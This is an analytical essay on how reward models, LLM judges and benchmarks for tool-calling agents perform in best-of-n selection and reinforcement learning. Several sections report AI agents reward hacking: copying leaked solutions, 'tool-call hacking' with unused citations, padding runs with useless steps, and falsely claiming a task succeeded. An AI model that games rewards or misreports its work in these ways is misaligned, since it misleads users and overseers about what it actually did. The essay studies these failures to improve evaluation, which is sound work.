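The xLAM-2-8B result could occur even if the reward model isn't bad at judging individual calls. Suppose a task takes ten steps, the assistant can't recover from a mistake, and the reward model picks a candidate at each step. A success rate of 67.0% then corresponds to getting 96.1% of the steps right, and 61.6% to 95.3%, so selection that lowers per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point would explain the whole loss. When the assistant is already right at 96% of steps, there are few mistakes for the reward model to correct and many good calls it could replace with worse ones.

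All the pairs in FC-RewardBench come from single-turn tasks, so it doesn't test how a reward model affects longer ones. A reward model can rank high on the benchmark and improve single-turn calls, but still make results on longer tasks worse.

IBM's error counts for Qwen3-1.7B on BFCL's single-turn tasks contain another loss:

| Error | Greedy decoding | Best-of-32 with ToolRM-14B |
|---|---|---|
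| wrong argument value | 321 | 231 |
| call although no tool fits | 185 | 210 |
| malformed output | 86 | 34 |
| wrong function name | 62 | 39 |
| missing optional parameter | 36 | 26 |
| wrong argument type | 31 | 24 |
| wrong number of calls | 21 | 9 |
| **total** | 742 | 573 |

Every type of error became less common except making a call when no tool could serve the request, which rose by 25. IBM's researchers conclude that ToolRM tends to favour making a call. Only 10,000 of its 180,000 training pairs covered requests that no tool can serve. An assistant that receives many such requests might do better without this reward model.

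Li and colleagues report that models with an accuracy below 50% on ToolPRMBench often made best-of-8 results worse. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since a reward model with 45% accuracy would find a single correct candidate among eight about 10% of the time, while picking one at random would find it 12.5% of the time.

Li and colleagues attribute the losses to weak reward models misguiding the search. But selection can also reduce accuracy when a reward model's choices are no better than random. Best-of-n needs varied candidates, so developers sample with some randomness, and a randomly chosen sample is often worse than the greedy output. A reward model has to make up that difference before selection improves on the greedy output. Researchers could separate the two effects by also reporting the accuracy of a random choice among the same candidates, which requires no extra computation.

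### Schema checks and majority votes

Greedy decoding is the alternative to selection that takes the least compute, but a developer who has already generated 32 candidates has better options. A program can take the first candidate that fits the schemas. It can also take a majority vote, which keeps the most common call, or the most common final answer if the candidates are whole runs. Neither method needs a reference call or a reward model.

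By IBM's count, a schema check could have caught 58 of the errors that remained after selection: 34 malformed outputs and 24 arguments of the wrong type. Removing these candidates before ToolRM scored them would have helped on any request where at least one other candidate was correct. ToolRM removed 194 errors and added 25, and 59 of those it removed were also of these two kinds. A fair estimate of the reward model's contribution would exclude those 59 and start from candidates that had already passed the check.

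Wrong argument values are a better reason to use a reward model, because schema validation misses most of them. ToolRM removed 90 of 321 such errors (28%).

A majority vote can also remove wrong values if the language model produces the right value more often than any particular wrong one. In the weather example, suppose 20 of 32 candidates request New York's temperature in Celsius, which is correct, and 12 in Fahrenheit. The vote picks the right call. If the numbers are reversed, it picks the wrong call, but a reward model could still pick the right one. With only two different calls to compare, a scalar reward model with 90% pairwise accuracy would be right 90% of the time, whichever call is in the majority. It therefore beats the vote only if the majority is wrong on more than 10% of such requests.

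Best-of-n selection with a reward model doesn't always beat a majority vote. In Lin and colleagues' single-turn BFCL tests, the majority vote did better for two of the three language models. The IBM paper reports majority-vote results on the five other benchmarks, but its BFCL table compares ToolRM only with greedy decoding.

Fan and colleagues compared selection with a vote on whole runs. For each of a set of GAIA research questions, they had eight runs and five judges to choose among them. (The paper's table calls the five models generators, but another table gives the same scores under "step evaluator", so they appear to be the judges.) The judges labelled each step and gave a verdict on the whole run, and the team tried four ways of using the results:

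- take the first run that the judge considers successful
- take the run with the most correct steps
- take the run with the highest share of correct steps
- keep the runs that the judge considers successful, then use the step labels to choose among them

A majority vote got 49.1% of the questions right. At least one of the eight runs was right on 77.4%, which is the most any selection method could achieve.

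| Judge | Step accuracy on GAIA | Verdict only | Most correct steps | Highest share of correct steps | Verdict, then steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 60.2 | 56.6 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 73.8 | 56.6 | 49.1 | 54.7 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 53.1 | 35.9 | 45.3 | 49.1 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 61.8 | 47.2 | 37.7 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
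| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 48.3 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 47.2 | 43.4 |

Of the 20 combinations of judge and method, 8 beat the vote, 3 tied with it and 9 did worse. All eight that beat it used a judge at least as large as Qwen3-30B, and seven of them used either DeepSeek with reasoning or Gemini. A judge has to read every run in full, while a vote only counts answers.

Fan and colleagues don't give the number of questions, but it was probably 53. Every percentage matches a whole number of questions out of 53, except 35.9%, which is off by one in the last digit. A multiple of 53 would also fit, but 53 is the simplest explanation. If there were 53 questions, the best selector answered 34 correctly, the vote answered 26, and a perfect selector would have answered 41.

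With 53 questions, the margin of error for 64.2% is about 13 points either way. The selector's lead of eight questions over the vote could be chance, depending on how often the two methods disagreed. If only the selector was right on eight questions and only the vote was right on none, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time. With counts of 14 and 6, that rises to about 12%. The best of 20 combinations is also likely to look better than it is, because the highest score tends to include some luck.

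The table more firmly supports using both kinds of label. For all five judges, combining step labels with the verdict improved on the verdict alone by one to eight questions. The verdict alone often leaves several runs tied, and taking the first of them ignores any differences in quality.

The benchmark score didn't reliably predict which judge would select best. Gemini labelled 73.8% of GAIA steps correctly, well ahead of the other judges, but came second at selecting runs. The two versions of DeepSeek differed by only 1.6 points in step accuracy, and the one with the lower accuracy selected the right run on eight more questions. Across the five judges, the two-stage results had a correlation of 0.63 with step accuracy and 0.77 with accuracy in finding the first error. Neither figure means much with only five judges, but the higher correlation for finding the first error makes sense, because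 a judge has to recognise which runs went wrong, and high step accuracy doesn't guarantee that.

The instructions given to a judge can matter as much as the choice of judge. By default, Fan and colleagues count later steps as wrong if they depend on an earlier mistake. When they had the judges assess each step independently, DeepSeek with reasoning's score fell from 64.2% to 50.9%, a difference of seven questions. Gemini's score fell by three questions, and DeepSeek without reasoning gained two. The team suggests that the default rule helps judges that can reliably follow the consequences of an error. This is plausible because the rule lowers the share of correct steps in a run that never recovers from a mistake, but changes of two or three questions are too small to support it.

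### When a reward model adds something

Selection only works if at least one candidate is right, so its success rate is the product of two parts:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of requests with a correct candidate} \times \text{share of those on which the method picks one}$$

On GAIA, at least one of the assistant's eight runs was right for 77.4% of the questions. The best selector chose a right answer on 82.9% of those, so its overall accuracy was 64.2% (77.4% × 82.9%). The vote chose a right answer on 63.4% of them, for an overall accuracy of 49.1% (77.4% × 63.4%). A better reward model can raise only the second percentage in each calculation. On the remaining 12 questions, none of the eight runs was right, so the assistant itself would have to improve or make more attempts.

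Selection can only return one of the original candidates, but revising a call can produce a new one. In the Qwen team's self-correction test, revision added 11.4 points with one critique and two calls, compared with 3.2 points for choosing among 16 candidates. If all 16 candidates contain the wrong date, selection can't fix it, but a critique can point it out. For calls like these, a developer with an LLM judge should try revision before generating more candidates. Scalar models can't be used this way, because a score doesn't show what to change.

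A reward model is most likely to be worth using when the language model is small, its candidates differ, and the correct one is often in the minority. It helps less when a large model gives nearly the same answer every time, or when most errors violate the schema. In long tasks, it can make results worse if the assistant rarely makes mistakes.

Developers can check most of this before they choose a reward model. They need a set of their own requests with known answers and n candidates for each. From these, they can calculate the accuracy of greedy decoding, of a random candidate that passes the schema check, of a majority vote and of a perfect selector. A reward model can improve on the vote by at most the gap between the vote and the perfect selector. If that gap is only two points, a reward model can add little. On GAIA it is 28 points, and with a gap that large, developers can use the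 same requests to measure how much of it a reward model closes.

The set must be fairly large because the gains are often small. If two methods give different results on a tenth of the requests, reliably detecting a three-point difference takes roughly 900 requests. The 823 ACEBench tasks are almost enough, but 53 GAIA questions would reveal only very large differences.

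## Does the reward stay reliable when a model is trained on it?

In best-of-n, a reward model scores calls that the language model would have made anyway, but in reinforcement learning its scores also change which calls the language model makes. If the reward model overrates some kind of wrong call, training makes that kind of call more common. The fixed pairs in a benchmark then stop resembling the calls that the reward model has to score.

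### How training magnifies a rare mistake

Suppose a language model answers a weather request correctly 70% of the time. The reward model gives nearly all of the wrong calls a low score, but one wrong call in 300 gets a higher score than the correct call:

| Call | Share of the language model's calls | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 70% | 2 |
| ordinary wrong call | 29.9% | 0 |
| overrated wrong call | 0.1% | 3 |

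If a benchmark drew its rejected calls at random from these mistakes, the reward model's pairwise accuracy would be 99.7%. Best-of-32 would pick a correct call about 97% of the time, because the overrated call would be among the candidates for only 3% of requests.

Reinforcement learning usually combines the reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training continued until no further improvement was possible, the probability of each call y would be

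$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

π₀ is the starting probability, r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β lets the model move further from π₀.

| Penalty β | Correct calls | Overrated wrong calls | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 70.0% | 0.1% | 1.40 |
| 1 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 1.90 |
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.0% | 2.00 |
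| 0.2 | 82.5% | 17.5% | 2.18 |
| 0.1 | 3.1% | 96.9% | 2.97 |

The average reward rises in every row, but accuracy peaks and then collapses. A developer who tracked only the reward would think training was going well.

Real training usually stops before this limit, and it can't reinforce a call that the model never tries. But with eight attempts per request, a call with a one-in-1,000 chance per attempt would turn up about once every 125 requests, which is often enough for training to reinforce it.

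### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented this pattern in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large reward model stand in for human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. This is called over-optimisation. They fitted the large model's score with two formulas:

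$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The constant a sets how fast the score improves at the start, and b sets how fast the improvement wears off. Both constants differ between the two methods. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

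Best-of-n sampling can't move far from the original model. Its KL divergence from that model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 2.5 for 32 candidates, and doubling the number of candidates adds less than 0.7. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so a reward model that is reliable for choosing among candidates may still fail in training. But the 2022 experiments used ordinary text answers, so their curves don't show how soon a reward for tool calls would fail.

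Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with results in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. The scores predicted best-of-n results well. In reinforcement learning, a high score didn't guarantee good results, and reward models did worse than their scores suggested when they were built on a different base model from the one being trained. They therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of just using that model. They didn't test tool calls, but the same mismatch could easily occur there. For example, IBM built its ToolRM models on Qwen2.5, and a developer might use them to train a Llama model.

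One remedy for over-optimisation is to collect new feedback on the language model's latest outputs and use it to update the reward model. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a paper on research agents, cites evidence that repeating this process helps, although each round helps less than the one before.

### Filtering the training data

IBM's data-filtering experiment is the main evidence that a reward model for tool calls can improve training. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on tool-calling examples, so the model learned by imitation and not from a reward. *ToolRM* compares three training sets with the untrained model:

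| Training examples | BFCL | ToolAlpaca | NexusRaven | API-Bank 1 | API-Bank 2 | SealTools | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 49.6 | 38.0 | 64.8 | 67.9 | 66.2 | 37.6 | 54.0 |
| all 16,000 | 54.1 | 43.0 | 75.5 | 57.4 | 63.5 | 72.7 | 61.0 |
| random 8,000 | 55.2 | 44.0 | 74.2 | 49.9 | 54.1 | 73.2 | 58.4 |
| best-scored 8,000 | 55.4 | 44.0 | 72.0 | 63.7 | 66.2 | 73.7 | 62.5 |

The best-scored examples beat both the random half and the full set, but their lead over the random half comes entirely from the two API-Bank tests. On the other four tests, the random half is ahead by an average of 0.4 points.

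On API-Bank, fine-tuning on the full set or the random half made Llama worse on both tests, while fine-tuning on the filtered examples made it worse on only one, and by less. The filter may have helped by removing examples that damaged an existing ability, without adding much new ability, which is a different benefit from the one the average implies. The second API-Bank test looks small. Its scores all match whole numbers out of 74, and if it has 74 tasks, the 12-point gap between the filtered and random sets is nine tasks.

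Most of the improvement over the untrained model comes from SealTools, where scores almost doubled with every training set. SealTools was also one of the four sources of training examples, so this gain is little evidence of the filter's effect or of performance on unfamiliar tools.

ToolRM's scores have no fixed scale across requests, so the top 8,000 could contain more examples of a type that happens to score highly, such as short conversations, as well as better calls. Comparing them with several random sets that have the same mix of sources and lengths would separate these explanations.

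Filtering is also closer to selection than to reinforcement learning. ToolRM scored each example once, before training began, and Llama never received the scores, so it could not learn by trial and error which outputs ToolRM overrates.

### Training the judge instead of the assistant

A reward model can itself learn a shortcut. Li and colleagues' first judge, which rated responses one at a time, copied the distribution of scores in its training data. They describe this failure as a form of reward hacking.

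An invented example shows how a judge can be rewarded for giving every response the same score. Suppose that 60% of the training responses have a score of 1, 20% have 0.75 and 20% have 0, and that the judge's reward is 1 minus the size of its error. A judge that always answers "1" gets an average reward of 0.75, regardless of what the responses contain. In a pairwise test with randomised order, always giving the same answer gets an average of only 0.5, so the judge has to compare the responses to do better.

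The reinforcement learning run on AgentProcessBench also trained a judge. Fan and colleagues didn't use its verdicts to train an assistant.

Their other findings point to two ways that doing so could reward an assistant even if its calls don't improve. The judges often labelled neutral steps as correct, so the assistant might learn to add harmless but useless steps. And if the reward were the share of correct steps, the assistant could raise it by giving up after its first mistake, as Qwen3-4B tended to do on difficult tasks.

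### Rules as the reward

When reference calls are available, developers can use a program as the reward and avoid a learned model's errors. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* tests this on six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and compares three methods: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates correct calls; GRPO with the partial-credit reward described earlier; and SFT on half the data followed by GRPO on the other half.

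The training data came from three public collections (xLAM, ToolACE and Glaive) and a mixture of them. The table shows how often each method gave the best result.

| Test | Settings | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same collection as in training | 18 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| other settings, as the paper counts them | 54 | 19 | 29 | 6 |
| other settings, without the mixture | 36 | 8 | 25 | 2 |

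The last row has one tie between SFT and GRPO. It leaves out models trained on the mixture, which contains training examples from all three collections, so those models are a poor test of transfer. Leaving them out makes GRPO's advantage on unfamiliar collections clearer than in the paper's own count.

The average margin is still small, at 0.8 points over the 54 settings and 1.4 over the 36. This is partly because GRPO sometimes failed badly. The next table shows accuracy on xLAM after training on ToolACE:

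| Model size | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 66.0 | 65.0 | 46.8 |
| 1.7B | 68.1 | 73.8 | 73.5 |
| 4B | 76.6 | 75.5 | 41.4 |
| 8B | 75.3 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| 14B | 77.8 | 79.9 | 79.3 |
| 32B | 78.3 | 81.5 | 57.0 |

Three of the six models lost between 19 and 35 points. More than half of ToolACE's examples need no call, while every xLAM example needs at least one, so these models may have learned to make fewer calls. But Glaive has even more examples without a call, and all six models improved on xLAM after GRPO training on Glaive. SFT also failed there for the two smallest models, which lost more than 20 points.

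The strong SFT results depend on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the study also tried SFT on all parameters:

| Test collection | SFT, all parameters | GRPO | SFT with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 80.4 | 83.3 | 88.0 |
| ToolACE | 22.8 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| Glaive | 44.1 | 46.1 | 47.6 |

GRPO beats one version of SFT and loses to the other on all three. This may help explain why two earlier studies, ToolRL and Nemotron-Tool-N1, reported better results from reinforcement learning than from SFT. Neither included a matched comparison with a method like LoRA across a broad range of model sizes.

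The study used the same scoring rule for the GRPO reward and the final test. This gives reinforcement learning a fair chance, since the model is trained for what the test measures, but it also means the test can't reveal faults in the rule. If the rule wrongly rejects calls that omit a default value, training discourages those calls and the test score rises. The study didn't include a learned reward, so its results don't show whether one would do better or worse than the rule.

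### A language model with a checklist as the reward

Many tasks have no single reference sequence of calls. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) used an LLM judge with a rubric, or checklist, written for each task. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on 3,000 tasks that use MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way to connect language models to tools such as calendars, databases and email. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked each checklist item as passed or failed, and the reward was the share of essential items passed.

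The team tested the model on MCP Atlas, another set of multi-step tasks:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| coverage of rubric items | 23.5% | 30.4% |
| tasks with a score of at least 0.50 | 15.8% | 31.9% |
| tasks with a score of at least 0.75 | 7.7% | 17.3% |

MCP Atlas scores runs against rubrics, as the training reward does. Dumitru and colleagues name the judge used in training but not the one used in the test. If both were Claude, the model could have gained points by learning what Claude accepts. A different judge would reduce that risk but not remove it, because language models can be lenient in the same ways, and changing the judge doesn't fix a rubric item that is too easy to satisfy.

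Other changes suggest that the model did learn something useful. After training, a higher proportion of its tool calls succeeded, it repeated fewer calls, and most runs ended with an explicit call to finish instead of hitting the step limit. A program could count all of these without a judge, but the team gives no figures for them.

Dumitru and colleagues argue that partial credit was essential. With an all-or-nothing reward, GRPO learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails. They say that because more than 85% of runs don't fully solve the task, most training batches would provide no signal. That depends on how often the model succeeds. With eight attempts per task, all of them fail 27% of the time if each has a 15% chance of success, and 66% of the time if each has a 5% chance. The team reports no run with an all-or-nothing reward, so it hasn't measured the benefit of partial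 credit.

Partial credit helps early in training, but it also rewards runs that fail the user. In one published example, a model correctly identifies who wrote the first comment on a support ticket, but then looks for customer feedback in a stock-market tool and wrongly reports that billing tickets have fallen by 100%. A checklist can still give this run credit for identifying the comment's author.

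### Documented reward hacking

*Maco-RL* (2026), which trains agents on several kinds of task at once, reports failures in rewards from both programs and LLM judges. In its programming tasks, agents found copies of the correct solution in places such as the project's history and installed packages. In one early run, they did so in 12.33% of all attempts on a set of tasks called CodeWorld, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward.

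These two figures imply that at most 29% of attempts earned a reward, and at most 16% earned one without such a copy. The average reward would have greatly overstated the agent's ability to write code. The checking program may have worked as designed, but it couldn't distinguish solving the problem from copying the answer. The developers removed the leaks and protected the test files.

An LLM judge caused a different problem on a group of tasks called Claw-Anything, where it penalised invalid tool use too lightly and contributed to repeated collapses in the reward. *Maco-RL* added stricter checks on execution, shortened the runs, and ended a run with zero reward as soon as the agent made a malformed call. Training then stayed stable for the next 100 steps. These changes were made together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered most. Still, a program can detect a malformed call with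 little computation, so there is little reason to leave that decision to a judge.

Rewarding tool use directly can also go wrong. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a reward model that searches for evidence before giving a verdict. Rewarding searches regardless of the verdict made the model search too much, and rewarding only correct verdicts made it search too little. *OpenReward* therefore rewards searches only if the final verdict is correct. This discourages pointless searches on questions the model gets wrong, but it could still reward unnecessary searches on questions the model would have got right without them.

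Search agents have another way to influence the reward, because their calls determine which sources it is based on. *Proof-of-Use* calls the resulting failures "tool-call hacking". For example, an agent could cite a page that it opened but didn't use, and a judge that only checks for a citation would approve.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) examines how much reinforcement learning contributes to cheating by comparing closely related models that differ in this training, on multi-step tasks where cheating is possible. A benchmark of fixed pairs can miss weaknesses that appear once an agent starts optimizing for high scores, because it tests only the reward model and not the trained agent.

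### Does a benchmark score predict the result of training?

There doesn't seem to be a published test of whether a reward model for tool calls stays reliable when another model is trained on it. IBM compared FC-RewardBench scores with best-of-32 results, and *ToolPRMBench* compared its scores with best-of-8 results, but neither comparison used reinforcement learning. One reason may be that developers have mostly trained tool-calling models with rule-based rewards. In 2025, *ToolRM* reported that no known reinforcement learning method for tool use scored the whole sequence of calls with a learned outcome reward model.

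The closest evidence comes from agents that operate a computer through its screen. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a process reward on labelled steps and then used it in training. The method divides a finished run into groups of steps with a common subgoal, such as opening a file or formatting a table. A language model scores each step from 0 to 1 for how well it served the subgoal, and each group for how well it served the task. The reward for a step is the product of the two scores, so a click that scores 0.8 in a group that scores 0.2 gets a reward of only 0.16.

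The method adds this reward to a program's verdict on the whole run:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\,A_{i,t}^{\text{process}}$$

Here i is the run and t is the step. Both terms are measured in standard deviations from the average, so if two of eight runs succeed, the outcome term is 1.73 or −0.58, as in the earlier GRPO example. Training encourages a step in a failed run only if its process reward is more than 1.2 standard deviations above average, and discourages a step in a successful run only if its process reward is more than 3.5 below. The program's pass-or-fail result therefore limits the harm that errors in the learned reward can do.

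The next table compares this method with SeekJudge, an earlier process reward. The middle columns show how well each method finds wrong steps in CUAStepBench, a set of computer-use runs with human labels. The last column gives the success rate on OSWorld desktop tasks after training, averaged over three test runs.

| Process reward in training | Precision | Recall | F1 | OSWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
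| none, outcome only | – | – | – | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge | 44.0–44.5 | 30.8–33.3 | 36.3–38.1 | 31.4% |
| adaptive groups | 30.6 | 57.2 | 39.9 | 34.5% |

The ranges cover SeekJudge's two best versions because Shang and colleagues don't specify which one they used for training. Before training, the agent succeeded on 22.6% of the tasks.

The reward with the higher F1 score also produced the better agent. A program checked the final state of the computer, so the agent couldn't have scored higher just by doing what a judge rates highly. But with only two process rewards, the rankings would match half the time by chance. They match on F1 and recall but not on precision, where SeekJudge is well ahead, so whether the benchmark appears to predict the result depends on the measure chosen. The percentages imply about 140 tasks, so the 3.1-point lead is roughly four tasks.

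More surprisingly, the agent did better with this reward added than with the outcome reward alone, even though about 70% of the steps it flagged as wrong were right according to the human labels. Scattered errors can partly cancel out over many runs, while a consistent preference for one kind of wrong step would build up, and benchmark accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two.

To test this directly for tool calls, researchers could take about a dozen reward models with known benchmark scores and use each to train a copy of the same language model. They would then check the results with a program that played no part in the reward. Halfway through training, they could also collect new pairs of calls from each copy and measure its reward model's accuracy on them. A drop from 90% to 70%, for example, would mean that the original score applied to calls the language model no longer makes.

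## Which failures do the benchmarks leave untested?

A benchmark score reflects only the kinds of mistake the benchmark contains. The four main reward benchmarks for tool calls all test wrong argument values, but they cover few of the mistakes that do lasting damage, such as issuing a refund that company policy forbids.

| Failure | FC-RewardBench | TRBench-BFCL | ToolPRMBench | AgentProcessBench |
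|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong argument value | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| calls in the wrong order | no | partly | yes | partly |
| a call when none is needed | no | no | partly | partly |
| poor recovery from a tool error | no | no | partly | yes |
| breach of a policy | no | no | no | yes |
| unwanted side effect | no | partly | partly | partly |
| false claim of success | no | no | partly | partly |
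| tools served over MCP | no | no | no | no |

"Yes" means that the benchmark's error types or labelling rules include the failure. "Partly" means that such cases can occur, but no rule or category fully covers them. "No" means that the benchmark's published description includes no such cases.

When IBM's ToolRM chose among 32 candidates, unnecessary calls became more common when no available tool fit the request. FC-RewardBench scores couldn't have predicted this increase, because both outputs in each of the benchmark's pairs contain a call, so it never tests whether a reward model favors an unnecessary call over no call.

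ToolPRMBench covers the order of calls best. For the ToolSandbox tasks, Li and colleagues told the labelling model to mark a step as wrong if it skipped a required milestone or reached a later one too early. The benchmark leaves out tools served over MCP because collecting the data and setting up the environments would have cost too much. A call over MCP still consists of a function name and arguments, so the protocol itself may make little difference to a reward model, and unfamiliar tools are probably the greater difficulty.

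AgentProcessBench covers the most failures, including policy breaches and invented tool results. In one of its runs, the assistant accepts a user's claim without calling a tool to check it. Comparing argument values would not reveal this error. But Fan and colleagues report accuracy by task source, not by type of failure, so a judge's score doesn't show how many policy breaches the judge caught.

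### One source for all four benchmarks

All four benchmarks take tasks from BFCL:

| Benchmark | Material from BFCL | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FC-RewardBench | all 1,500 pairs | 100% |
| TRBench-BFCL | all 2,983 pairs | 100% |
| ToolPRMBench | 111 of 445 test pairs | 25% |
| AgentProcessBench | 250 of 1,000 runs | 25% |

The BFCL runs in AgentProcessBench are fairly long, so they contain about 30% of its steps.

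BFCL's tasks and answers are public, and the correct calls in FC-RewardBench and TRBench-BFCL come directly from those answers. A judge may therefore have seen test material during training, which is called contamination. Suppose a judge has memorized the answers to 20% of the tasks and is right on 75% of the rest. It would score 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 80%, five points above its accuracy on the tasks it hasn't memorized. Contamination could raise its scores on both benchmarks in the same way, so a good result on one wouldn't confirm a good result on the other.

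Memorised answers can't have helped much on ToolPRMBench's BFCL pairs, where 14 of the 17 models scored below 50%. The correct action in these pairs is often a language model's correction rather than BFCL's own answer. On the other two benchmarks, developers could test for contamination by renaming the functions and parameters and changing the values in both calls. A judge should then do noticeably worse only if it was relying on remembered answers instead of understanding the request.

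Errors in BFCL's reference answers can also spread to all four benchmarks. In FC-RewardBench and TRBench-BFCL, a faulty answer directly becomes a faulty label. In ToolPRMBench, the model that diagnosed failed runs received the reference answer. AgentProcessBench's annotators had the official solutions, but Fan and colleagues told them to verify every step themselves, which should have caught some of these errors.

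Agreement between the benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that each reward model's score is the sum of its real ability to judge calls (T), its fit with BFCL's conventions (B) and random noise (e), and that these three are unrelated. The correlation between two BFCL-based benchmarks is then

$$r = \frac{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_B^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_B^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where each σ² is the variance of that part across reward models. If T and B each have a variance of 1 and the noise has 0.5, the two benchmarks correlate at 0.80. Yet each correlates with real ability at only 0.63. If the second benchmark came from a different source with its own conventions, the correlation between the two would fall to 0.40.

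The BFCL part affects the ranking more in ToolPRMBench than in AgentProcessBench. ToolPRM-GRPO ranks first in ToolPRMBench, but it falls behind all three commercial judges when the BFCL part is left out. In AgentProcessBench, the top three judges on first-error accuracy (Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi-K2.5, both with reasoning, and GPT-5.2-Chat) stay in the same order without it, although GPT-5.2 with reasoning rises from sixth to fourth. FC-RewardBench and TRBench-BFCL don't allow this comparison because they contain only BFCL data.

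### When an agent wrongly reports success

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains why a grader that reads only the final reply might pass a failed run. In its example, a traveller asks a support agent for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty.

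A judge with the full transcript has a better chance, because the transcript shows that the agent never made the call to change the booking. The judge's task is harder if the agent changed the wrong booking and the tool returned "success", because it would have to compare the booking number with earlier messages. If a tool changed something that its result didn't mention, the transcript would contain no evidence of the change. People who label runs from the same transcript would miss it too, so a benchmark built on their labels would count the judge's mistake as a correct answer.

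ThinkingBox, which Microsoft researchers introduced in August 2026, instead checks the records that an agent leaves behind. In Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, each attempt works as follows:

1. The program loads a known set of records into a fresh copy of the company's systems.
2. The agent talks to a simulated user, who gives some details only when asked, and calls tools over MCP.
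3. The program collects the final records and the side effects.
4. Hidden checks compare these with the required outcome.

The agent passes only if every check passes:

$$V = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i, \qquad c_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here m is the number of checks and cᵢ is the result of the i-th check. In the quiet-room task, the booking must contain the request and the support ticket must be marked solved. The program computes a hash of the final database, a short code that changes if the data change, and compares it with the hash of the expected database. An unrequested change to another customer's booking would make the run fail. The agent can make its calls in any order that produces the right records.

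The same task also requires the agent to warn the traveller that a quiet room isn't guaranteed. An LLM judge checks for the warning, because the agent could phrase it in many ways. The program checks the records, so the judge only has to answer one narrow question about the text.

Only 30 of the 507 tasks in ThinkingBox-Bench have such checks on the final reply. On the other 477, an agent could refund $40 correctly, tell the customer that the refund was $60, and still pass. ThinkingBox is good at catching agents that claim success without making the required changes, but it mostly doesn't test whether an agent describes its correct changes accurately.

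Like BFCL's state check, this exact comparison can fail a run over a harmless difference in text. If an agent wrote "away from lifts" instead of "away from elevators", the hash would differ unless the tool standardised the text.

### Results over 20 attempts

The 507 tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Each model attempted every task 20 times, or 10,140 runs per model. The table combines results from the paper with task counts from PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of Microsoft's later work. A "wrong update" is a failed run in which a tool changed the records but left them in the wrong state.

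| Model | Average success | Tasks passed all 20 times | Wrong updates, share of failed runs | Wrong updates, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 8.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 2.1% | 1.0% |

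(The paper gives higher all-20 rates for Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, 17.60% and 10.93%, but neither corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 507. Microsoft recalculated its figures for repeated attempts after the paper.)

Models with similar average scores can differ widely in how consistently they pass tasks. GPT-6 Astra passes 231 tasks every time and succeeds on 23% of its attempts at the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol passes 82 tasks every time but succeeds on 55% of its other attempts. A reward model that selects among runs could improve GPT-5.6 Sol's results more, because more of its tasks probably have both good and bad runs to choose from.

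Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, so a perfect selector could raise its success rate from 51.7% to 89.4%. But this would work only if each attempt ran on a separate copy of the records, not on a company's live database.

Most of the failures leave evidence in the transcript. On average across 14 models, 79.9% of failed runs contained a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent didn't recover from. In some of these, the agent carried on as if the action had worked. A judge could find the error message, but it would also have to check whether the agent later fixed the problem.

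Wrong updates made up 10.3% of failures on average. They are harder to spot in text because the tool reported success. The strongest models rarely make them, but o3-pro did in about 22% of all its runs. The true shares may be higher because the researchers gave each failed run only one category, so a run with both a tool error and a wrong update could count as a tool error.

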